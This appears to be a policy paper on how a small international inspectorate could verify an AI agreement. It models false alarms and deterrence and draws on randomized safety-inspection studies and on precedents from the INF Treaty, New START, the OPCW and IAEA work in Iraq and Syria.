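Inspectors sometimes report a violation where there is none. If this happens on 5 per cent of visits to honest sites, an inspectorate that makes 20 such visits a year can expect about one false alarm a year.

True alarms would be far rarer. If one of the 93 sites is cheating and inspectors recognise the violation half the time, they will find it about once in nine years. About nine alarms in ten would therefore be false even though a site is cheating. Other governments would soon start to dismiss alarms, and a government that expected this would have less to fear from a true one.

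The inspectorate can investigate each alarm before it reports anything, but that uses up visits. If an investigation takes as much work as three ordinary visits, and 5 per cent of visits lead to one, the budget for 20 visits covers only about 17 random ones. If 20 per cent do, it covers 12 or 13. In that case, the annual chance of a visit to any given site drops to about 13 per cent, and L has to be 6.4 times g instead of 3.7 times.

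False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because they punish governments that comply. Let f be the chance that an honest government suffers the loss L anyway. Complying now costs f × L on average, so cheating stops paying only when

L/g > (1 − p)/(p − f)

If the chance of catching a cheat (p) is 21.5 per cent and the chance of wrongly punishing an honest government (f) is 10 per cent, the loss from punishment (L) has to be at least 6.8 times the gain from undetected cheating (g). If f were as high as p, no punishment would deter cheating, because an honest government would be punished as often as a cheat.

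Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but then they miss more violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir that offers one way to handle this trade-off. The inspector first decides what rate of false alarms is tolerable, then picks the test within that limit that misses the fewest violations when the host cheats in whatever way is hardest to detect. For an AI agreement, the governments would have to agree on the tolerable rate before anyone could design the test. They might find this uncomfortable, because it means admitting in advance that some accusations will be wrong.

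### When the violation is over before the visit

The break-even rule assumes that a government caught cheating loses what it gained. That is reasonable if inspectors interrupt a training run. But if they discover the run six months later, the government already has the model and can keep copies. It then keeps g even if it is caught, so deterring it requires L to exceed g/p. With the 21.5 per cent chance of a visit, L has to be about 4.7 times g instead of 3.7 times.

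This difference is fairly small, so late detection can still deter, but only if the records still show what happened and other governments can still punish the cheat. Those governments may no longer dare to if the forbidden model gives its owner a big military or economic advantage.

If the host can falsify its records, inspectors might be able to catch a run only while it is under way. The 20 random visits had about a 2 per cent chance of overlapping with a particular 29-day run, so L would have to be about 49 times g to deter it. A developer can save a half-trained model and continue later, so a host with a few days' notice could pause the run until the inspectors have left.

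The IAEA sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a state has diverted nuclear material. The traditional goal is one month for material that could go into a weapon almost directly, such as separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment, such as natural or low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into a bomb component.

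A forbidden training run belongs in the most urgent category. The imagined hall with 100,000 chips would finish one in 29 days, and a hall with 200,000 would take about two weeks. Visiting each of the 93 sites every month would take 1,116 visits a year. If each visit took five inspectors five days, the total would be 27,900 inspector-days, about twice what the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023. Even monthly visits would often come too late, because a run could begin the day after one visit and end just before the next.

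The AI case is also harder than this comparison suggests. Stolen plutonium still has to be made into a bomb, so inspectors who notice the theft within a month may give other governments time to act. Inspectors who discover an AI model after it is finished are too late to stop what the agreement was meant to prevent.

A slower run gives inspectors more chances to catch it. With 50,000 chips, the run takes 58 days, or about two months. Von Stengel's formula covers violations that bring a gain only when their second part succeeds, as when a thief needs several thefts to collect enough material for a bomb. With three inspections in twelve months and L equal to g, the host's expected gain is 0.55 for a one-month violation and 0.40 for a two-month one. With six inspections, the gains are 0.18 and 0.08. The longer violation has the lower expected gain even if the only punishment for getting caught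 in the first month is that the run ends. So limits on the size of a data centre, or on the speed of the connections inside it, can help a small inspectorate by making violations take longer.

For quick violations, though, visits alone can't deliver timely detection, and would mostly serve to deter hosts from tampering with the instruments that can.

### Safety inspections in California

Governments don't always calculate like the players in these games. Nobody can assign arms control inspections at random to see how more frequent inspections affect cheating by states, but researchers have done something similar with companies.

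California's workplace safety agency picked firms in dangerous industries for random inspections from 1996 to 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the agency had not picked. All had a single workplace. They paired firms from the same industry and region, and matched them as closely as possible by size.

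Levine (2012) summarised the results for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period studied. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or drove firms out of business.

The injury counts came from insurance claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often find that those logs are incomplete and order the firm to keep better ones, so a firm can appear more dangerous after an inspection only because it has started recording more of its injuries. An AI inspectorate should expect the same effect, so a rise in recorded irregularities during its first years may only mean that companies are keeping better records.

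Levine slightly overstated the study's design by presenting it as a randomised trial. According to CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's service for rating research, the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery and lost, so they had to construct the control group by matching. CLEAR therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate.

The same researchers later studied a real lottery for inspections, which the federal safety agency ran between 2001 and 2010 among 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that serious injuries fell by 3 per cent at workplaces the lottery picked and by 4 per cent at those inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance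 (p = 0.07).

This estimate is conservative because inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect at 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years. Together, the studies suggest that a single random inspection probably does a modest amount of good.

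But they don't really test the break-even rule, which is about uninspected firms that behave well because they might be inspected. Levine acknowledged that his method couldn't measure this effect. If the threat of inspection made the control firms safer too, the study would underestimate how much inspections improve safety. On the other hand, firms may have improved because an inspector pointed out a hazard they hadn't noticed, which would be education rather than deterrence. Education wouldn't stop a government from deliberately hiding a training run, because the government already knows it is breaking the agreement.

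### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to testing what happens when inspections become more likely. The state's pollution regulator had too few inspectors to visit factories as often as the rules required. Researchers paid for extra visits to a random half of 960 heavily polluting plants.

According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary by the research network J-PAL, 481 plants received the extra inspections and 479 did not. Each plant in the first group was assigned a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three assigned visits a year on average. The regulator's staff made these visits but could not choose the plants.

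Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that the plants complied only slightly more when the number of inspections more than doubled. This is consistent with the break-even rule, because a higher chance of detection changes the behaviour only of those who were close to their break-even point. If cheating is worthwhile until the chance reaches 40 per cent, raising it from 10 to 20 per cent has no effect. Many plant operators may also have expected little punishment for ordinary violations, so that even near-certain detection would not have deterred them.

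Duflo and colleagues suggest another reason, that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that better targeting of inspections in American workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

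The advice to choose sites by lottery still applies despite these results. A polluting factory in Gujarat is usually dirty for years and does little to look clean, whereas a cheating government will try to make the forbidden site look like the least suspicious one on the list. If inspectors always go where the data look odd, a government that can fake the data knows it is safe.

An inspectorate could split its visits. Suppose it sends ten of its 20 visits to the sites that look most suspicious, and draws the other ten at random from the remaining 83. If the cheating site has a 40 per cent chance of being among the ten suspicious ones, the total chance of a visit is

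0.40 + 0.60 × 10/83 = 47 per cent,

more than twice the 21.5 per cent from a pure lottery. If the government hides the site perfectly, the chance is still 10/83, or 12 per cent, whereas targeting all 20 visits would leave no chance at all. The right split depends on how easily the host can fool the monitoring. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

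### From companies to governments

A state can fine or close a company that breaks the law. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory or cut off its electricity, and it still had trouble getting plants to comply. No authority has such power over the United States or China. Other governments would have to impose the loss in the break-even rule, and they might prefer to ignore a violation because they would also suffer from a trade war or an arms race.

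The experiments also measured averages across hundreds or thousands of firms. A 9 per cent drop in injuries is a success for a safety agency, but the same drop in cheating would reassure nobody in an AI agreement with a few large powers and perhaps only one violation that matters.

In some ways, inspections are more likely to deter a government than a small factory. A small factory may not know its chance of being inspected, or think about it much. A government considering a secret training run that costs billions of dollars will have officials who work out the chance of being caught, and it may care more about a scandal than a factory owner does about a fine. It also needs many people to keep quiet. So an inspection programme that made little difference to factories might still deter a government, if other governments had made clear beforehand how they would respond to a violation.

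## What small inspection teams achieved at declared sites

For decades, governments have let small teams of foreign inspectors into missile bases, chemical plants and nuclear facilities that they had listed in advance. The inspectors have found few violations there. Inspections may have deterred cheating, but the hosts may also never have wanted to cheat, or may have cheated without being caught. How plausible each explanation is depends on what the inspectors could see.

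### Thirty people at a factory gate

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the similar but permitted SS-25. The two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history. The second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors, who weren't allowed into the factory, had to find a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister.

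Each side could station up to 30 people at one of the other's plants. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Both groups of inspectors could patrol the fence and check what left the plant at any hour. At Votkinsk, the Americans measured every railcar large enough to hold a banned missile and had the right to X-ray it with a scanner called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile at random and look into the open canister.

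Those eight openings were a useful backup to the scanner. If 50 missiles left the plant in a year and five were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have had about a 60 per cent chance of exposing at least one, even if the scanner missed all five.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah had a simpler job. The Americans built a two-mile fence around 185 acres of the plant, with one exit road for large vehicles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week, but the inspectors could look inside only those with cargo bigger than the first stage of a Pershing II missile. They could safely ignore the rest, whose cargo was too small to contain a missile stage.

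AI chips fit in a suitcase, so inspectors at the gate of a data centre would have to search nearly everything. Searching 450 vehicles a week at half an hour each would take 225 hours, more than one person on duty around the clock could manage. Gate inspectors also couldn't stop someone from sending a finished model out over a cable.

Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor that ran and maintained the equipment, which left about seven officers and treaty specialists. An AI inspectorate with the same mix would need few experts on the agreement itself but many technicians.

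The scanner caused the worst dispute. Soviet officials questioned its safety and how the Americans would store its recordings, and by March 1990 they still hadn't accepted it as ready for use. That month, three railcars carrying missiles left Votkinsk without a scan, over American objections. The inspectors measured the railcars by hand and got one canister opened. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and the two governments sent experts to the plant, where they spent five days going through the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, the inspectors had been at Votkinsk for 20 months. A host that wants to obstruct inspections can delay them for a long time by raising technical objections, some of which may be sincere.

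Accounts differ on how long the Americans stayed. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, dates the end of INF monitoring at both plants to 31 May 2001, a month short of 13 years after it began. But under START, a treaty on long-range missiles, the Americans also had a separate right to monitor Votkinsk from January 1995, and they were still there in 2007. START did not allow X-rays, so inspectors looked at each canister and recorded a unique identifier on each missile.

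The inspectors could confirm that no SS-20s left Votkinsk by the gate. They could learn nothing there about missiles from another factory.

### Eighteen visits a year to 35 sites

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each country could visit the other's sites 18 times a year, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Neither had inspectors living at those sites. Ten of the visits, called Type One inspections, were to sites with deployed weapons, and the other eight were to sites with only non-deployed ones. Both countries used all 18 visits in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

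That is close to the 20 visits in the reference case, but Russia had only 35 sites to inspect. The average time between visits would be two years for a Russian site and more than four and a half years for one of the 93 AI sites.

The previous treaty, START I, had allowed 28 short-notice visits a year to 70 sites. Under New START, the number of visits per site rose by 29 per cent. Admiral Mullen, then America's most senior military officer, said the treaty brought almost twice as many inspections per facility, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That is true only if each Type One visit counts as two, because it combined checks that had needed separate visits under START I.

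Inspectors learned a lot from each visit because they had detailed declarations to check. The United States and Russia exchanged a database of their weapons, updated every six months, and told each other how many warheads each missile carried. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains why such detail helps even when a government lies. If Russia reports the number of missiles at each base, one visit can expose a false figure, whereas the other side would have to know about many bases to disprove a national total.

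Suppose a country has 500 missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 50 of them, which gives it 100 more warheads than it declared. If inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the country puts two extra warheads on only one missile, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding it, but two warheads among more than a thousand hardly matter.

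Random checks worked well for New START because a country would have to cheat on many missiles to gain much. An AI agreement doesn't have this advantage if inspectors choose among sites, since one forbidden training run at one site could matter a great deal. It would have the advantage if inspectors could choose among jobs or hours of computing, because a large run takes up many of them. This is a good reason to combine a few visits with the random reruns that Harack and colleagues propose.

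### How both treaties ended

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) notes that they never resumed and that Russia suspended its participation in them after launching its full-scale war against Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the whole treaty, blaming American violations.

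*The New START Treaty* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives Moscow's side. Russia objected that the United States had stopped counting 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers that it described as converted. Russia said this put the United States 101 over the limit, but the two figures add up to 97, and Sputnik doesn't explain the other four. President Trump called New START a bad deal and said that it was "being grossly violated".

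The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Half a year later there were still no limits and no talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A source told the newspaper that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

From 2014, the United States said that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations in return. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, so neither government could demand a visit to settle the matter, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

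In both cases, the main consequence was that the treaty ended, which freed both the accuser and the accused from its limits. So L, the loss in the break-even rule, was little more than the treaty's value to the government that broke it. For a government that already finds the limits a burden, that value could be close to zero.

Both treaties had a joint commission for disputes, but neither commission could punish anyone. In 1990 the two governments settled the argument over the scanner within weeks because both wanted the INF Treaty to work. Once they no longer did, its commission couldn't save it. An agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness unless they agreed on penalties in advance, preferably ones that hurt only the violator.

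However, the two treaties don't show that accusations alone destroy agreements, because the United States also disliked limits that didn't apply to China, and the war in Ukraine had ruined relations with Russia. New START also lasted for almost six years without inspections. During that time each side could still count the other's silos and submarines from space, but not the warheads inside a missile.

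### How chemical inspectors choose their plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts plants by how easily someone could turn their products into weapons. Schedule 1 covers substances such as sarin that have almost no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The last group is other plants that make organic chemicals and could switch to making dangerous ones. The OPCW (2025) counted 200 inspections of such plants in 2024.

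| Type of plant | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 2,223 | 11 |

Each year the OPCW visits about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection. At that rate, the average plant would wait 25 years for a visit. However, inspectors go to the few dozen Schedule 1 facilities far more often than to ordinary plants.

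The OPCW decides how often to visit each Schedule 2 plant by assessing the risk it poses. It selects plants in the last two groups by a lottery, weighted by what it knows about each plant and by the need to spread inspections fairly across the world. Under the convention, these plants get five days' notice. The yearly limit on such inspections in any country is three plus 5 per cent of its declared plants in these two groups, or 20, whichever is lower.

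This limit protects countries from harassment, but it would badly weaken an AI agreement. A country with 40 of the 93 sites could receive at most five visits a year, so each of its sites would have a 12.5 per cent chance of a visit instead of 21.5 per cent. If two countries had most of the sites, an inspectorate with a budget for 20 visits might not be allowed to make them all.

The lottery also depends on an up-to-date list of sites. For 2023, 88 countries declared plants or activities to the OPCW, and 68 of them did so on time (OPCW, 2025). Late declarations may do little harm for chemical plants, which change slowly. They could matter more for AI, because a company could fill a new data centre with chips and finish a training run during a delay of several months.

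The number of inspections has also fallen. India (2025) complained that the OPCW carried out 241 a year before the pandemic but planned only 210 for 2026, and argued that going back to 241 shouldn't count as an increase. The budget the OPCW (2025) adopted that November provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. A small inspectorate can lose a sixth of its inspections for years without anyone accusing it of giving up, as the OPCW did between the pandemic and 2024. If the inspectorate has publicly committed to fixed odds of inspection, as von Stengel recommends, such a cut would break the commitment.

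Plants can prepare thoroughly for these inspections. The UK government (2016) published a guide for British companies that covers the process from the first notification to the final paperwork, with separate advice for each type of plant and a template of the inspectors' preliminary report. The guide probably makes visits quicker and less frightening for honest companies, but dishonest ones can also learn from it what the inspectors will ask for.

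### How nuclear inspectors check the books

Much of the IAEA's routine work resembles an audit. A state reports how much nuclear material it has at each facility, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Baker notes that inspectors rely heavily on simple methods, such as counting containers and tipping cans to feel their weight. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories to catch subtler tricks, such as someone taking a little material from many cans. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material since the last visit, so inspectors can come less often.

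Inspectors also check buildings against the floor plans the state submitted, both during construction and afterwards. An AI inspectorate could do the same with few resources. Many of the largest AI data centres are still under construction, and inspectors who saw the cables and power lines before the walls were closed up could more easily notice a hidden room later.

Some IAEA inspections come at short notice, so that the host has little time to remove evidence. A safeguards text for a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia lets inspectors who are already at a covered site go anywhere on it with two hours' notice, and otherwise requires at least 24 hours' notice, according to Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. The IAEA's board approved the text in November 2026, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *UN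 nuclear watchdog chief*, but American lawmakers had yet to approve the deal.

The safeguards in the US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement cover only declared sites. Saudi Arabia has not signed the Additional Protocol, which would let inspectors visit other sites at short notice. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, nevertheless called the arrangement "very satisfactory". He was running for UN secretary-general and needed Washington not to oppose him, so his praise is weaker evidence. Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement* reported that he also said the IAEA would get access to any Saudi sites for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel.

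A day's notice is short for a nuclear plant, because nobody can dismantle an enrichment hall overnight and tiny particles of uranium may remain for inspectors to find. An AI company could pause a training run within minutes, so even two hours' notice would be too long unless instruments outside its control had already recorded what the chips were doing. The Saudi text still supports the case for stationing inspectors at the most important sites, because inspectors who are already there need to give only two hours' notice instead of a day's.

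The IAEA reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. It reached none for the other 15, all of which had little or no nuclear material and an outdated agreement that gave inspectors too little information to reach one. This partly addresses the worry about false assurance, because the IAEA doesn't announce that it found nothing wrong in a country it can't properly inspect. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, although withholding a conclusion about China would be much harder than withholding one about Fiji or Oman, which had outdated agreements of this kind until 2024.

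The United States and China are among the five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections voluntarily. For these five, the IAEA could conclude only that material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use, or that the state had withdrawn it under the rules. So the IAEA's inspection system, the largest in the world, offers little precedent for checking a great power's whole programme. START and New START are closer precedents, since they covered the weapons that the American and Russian governments cared about most.

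### Who inspects, and how a score ranks the treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements helps show how typical these cases are. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the two states in a bilateral agreement usually inspect each other, while treaties with many members often use an institution's staff.

Institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Two-party treaties relied instead on satellites and other national technical means. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with these means, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, come from two-party treaties. Institutions usually have no satellites of their own, which may be why they install cameras.

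An American-Chinese agreement that relied mainly on automatic monitoring would therefore differ from what pairs of states have usually done. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, because it combined resident inspectors with an X-ray machine.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used data on 31 agreements from the same source to give each a Composite Verification Intensity Score, a 0-to-100 measure of how intensively the agreement is verified.

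| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Automatic triggers for inspections and coverage of the phases in a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5. Provisions for national technical means and the independence of the inspectors count for less, because Wan and colleagues regard them as part of the institutional framework rather than as direct verification.

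These weights are a matter of judgement and can change the ranking. If one treaty scores 9 out of 10 for access and 3 for independence, and another scores the reverse, they average 7 and 5 when access counts twice as much as independence, but 5 and 7 when independence counts twice as much. A government that distrusts its rival's inspectors might well give independence more weight. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the problem by offering an interactive tool that lets users set their own weights.

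The score leaves out the number of visits, which matters more for a small inspectorate. New START scores within two points of START I, although it allowed over a third fewer short-notice inspections. The score is also based on the treaty as written, so New START would have kept its 56.84 throughout the years when no inspections took place.

Treaties on high-risk weapons tend to have more intensive verification, scoring about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scores near the bottom, and Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar arsenals and wanted similar access to each other's sites. Washington and Beijing may be in that position on AI if each thinks the other could win the race, but probably not if one is confident of its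 lead.

### What a clean record can mean

Inspectors have been most successful at confirming events they witnessed. When the INF Treaty took effect, American teams were preparing to watch the Soviet Union count and dismantle 1,752 missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. The last SS-20 was gone by May 1991. In July 2023, the OPCW finished verifying the elimination of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. In both cases the hosts had declared the weapons and agreed to get rid of them, so the inspectors mainly had to confirm that they did. The closest task for AI inspectors would be watching a company destroy surplus chips.

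Small inspection teams have much less experience of catching governments that tried to cheat. Baker reviewed the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned missile, and the systems detected all of them. But these systems include satellites and intelligence services as well as inspectors. The missile that led to the American accusation of 2014 was discovered long after the inspectors' right to inspect had ended.

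Baker's count also can't include attempts that nobody noticed. If three governments had cheated and verification had caught only one, the count would show one known attempt and one detection. Even catching all three would be weak evidence that verification is reliable, because a system that detects half of all violations catches three out of three about one time in eight.

Deterrence is even harder to establish. *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports Senate testimony by Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the New START talks. Warner said inspections would help deter cheating because each side would know that the other could uncover false declarations. His reasoning is sensible, but he was asking senators to approve the treaty and had no results yet.

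A clean record is evidence against cheating, but it cannot show whether inspections deter the host or the host has no wish to cheat. Suppose these two explanations and a third, that the host cheats every year, seem equally likely at the start. If inspectors have an 11 per cent chance of catching a cheat each year, as in the reference case when they recognise half of the violations they visit, ten years without a finding reduce the probability that the host is cheating from 33 to about 13 per cent. If they have a 50 per cent chance, it falls almost to zero. In both cases, the other two explanations remain equally likely.

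Governments could try to separate these two by seeing whether a host behaves differently once inspections stop. New START might have offered such a test after 2020, but the inspectors had been counting the warheads, so ending their visits removed the best evidence as well as the deterrent. An AI agreement could avoid this by keeping power meters and network taps running whether or not anyone visits. The inspectorate could then randomly vary how often it visits each site, as researchers did with the factories in Gujarat. It still might not learn much, because a single government could decide what happens at all the sites in its country.

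## Whether a small inspectorate can find undeclared sites

If a government builds a data centre and leaves it off the list, inspectors who choose their visits from the list will never go there. This would remain true if their budget rose from 20 visits a year to 93, enough to see every listed site.

Suppose a cheating government is equally likely to use a listed or an unlisted site, and inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. Their chance of catching it in a year rises from about 11 per cent with 20 visits to 50 per cent with 93, which is enough to cover every listed site, and more visits can't raise it. In practice, thorough checks of listed sites may lead the government to cheat at unlisted ones instead.

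Visits to listed sites can still produce leads. Inspectors might find that chips are missing from a hall, or that several engineers have left for jobs nobody will describe. Without a lead, a small team is very unlikely to find a hidden site. If a country has one hidden data centre and 5,000 industrial buildings large enough to hold it, inspectors who visit 20 of them at random have a 0.4 per cent chance of finding it. If intelligence narrows the search to 40 buildings, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Finding hidden sites therefore depends much more on information than on the number of inspectors.

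### How Iraq's hidden programme came to light

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site. He later helped the IAEA search the country.

A routine check of Iraq's declared highly enriched uranium in November 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, also gave no warning. Iraq later admitted that it had planned to divert all of the uranium to a bomb after the check, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

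After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear weapons material and authorised the IAEA to inspect any suspected site. The IAEA planned the search with a leader, three senior professionals and two clerical staff, and sent a first team of 35 people in May 1991. The team found most of the declared uranium. But at the suspect buildings, the Iraqis had removed the equipment and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover their traces. The best clue was that Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, had far more electrical equipment than a transformer factory would need.

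The breakthrough came from outside the inspectorate. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* describes how an Iraqi engineer defected and revealed that Iraq had built electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. American analysts had discounted this method because the United States had found it slow and inefficient in the 1940s.

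The discs were magnets from these machines, and the second inspection team went looking for them. At one military camp, guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. At the next camp the team arrived without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July, facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq declared that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. Iraq also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

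Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the hidden programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

Even then, the inspectors didn't know everything. Iraq denied any work on weapons until October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It concealed a crash programme to build a bomb until August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel had left the country. Iraqi officials then told the IAEA that he had ordered them to withhold the information. By that time inspectors had been searching a defeated country for four years with the Security Council's backing, and no inspectorate would have that kind of power in the United States or China.

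### What the Additional Protocol changed

Iraq's programme, along with events in South Africa and North Korea, led to the Additional Protocol, according to interviews in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* from PNNL, an American government laboratory. The IAEA's board approved a model text in 1997, and each state decides whether to accept it.

In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit at short notice to check these declarations, and can ask for access to other places if they find an inconsistency. They can also take swabs for laboratories to analyse.

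Swabs work well for detecting uranium because it leaves particles behind, which inspectors found at undeclared locations in Iran. Computing leaves no similar residue. If a government removed the chips from a secret data centre, inspectors might still find thick power cables and cooling pipes, but these wouldn't show what the chips had computed.

The wider declarations would be easier to copy. An AI agreement could require governments to report data centres, along with chip production, large electricity connections and big orders for cooling equipment. To hide a site, a government would then have to keep several sets of records consistent.

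A small inspectorate would need time to become confident that a state has no undeclared sites. In 2024, the IAEA still couldn't rule out undeclared nuclear activities in nearly half of the states that have accepted its wider inspection rights.

### Gaps in Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus nearly led to American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. But OPCW inspectors found inconsistencies in the declaration and kept asking about them for more than a decade.

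From 2014, OPCW inspectors identified 26 unresolved issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Only seven had been settled by March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's voting rights after finding that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, according to the Hindustan Times article *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. No state had lost its voting rights before, but the penalty didn't lead inspectors to the missing weapons.

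After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government gave inspectors access. Over 100 locations may have been part of the old chemical weapons programme. The OPCW visited 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026, the same pace as the reference case assumes. At that rate it would need five years to visit them all, even with the government's help and tens of thousands of pages of documents.

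The host's help didn't always prevent losses. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the government postponed a visit because the area wasn't safe. When inspectors arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

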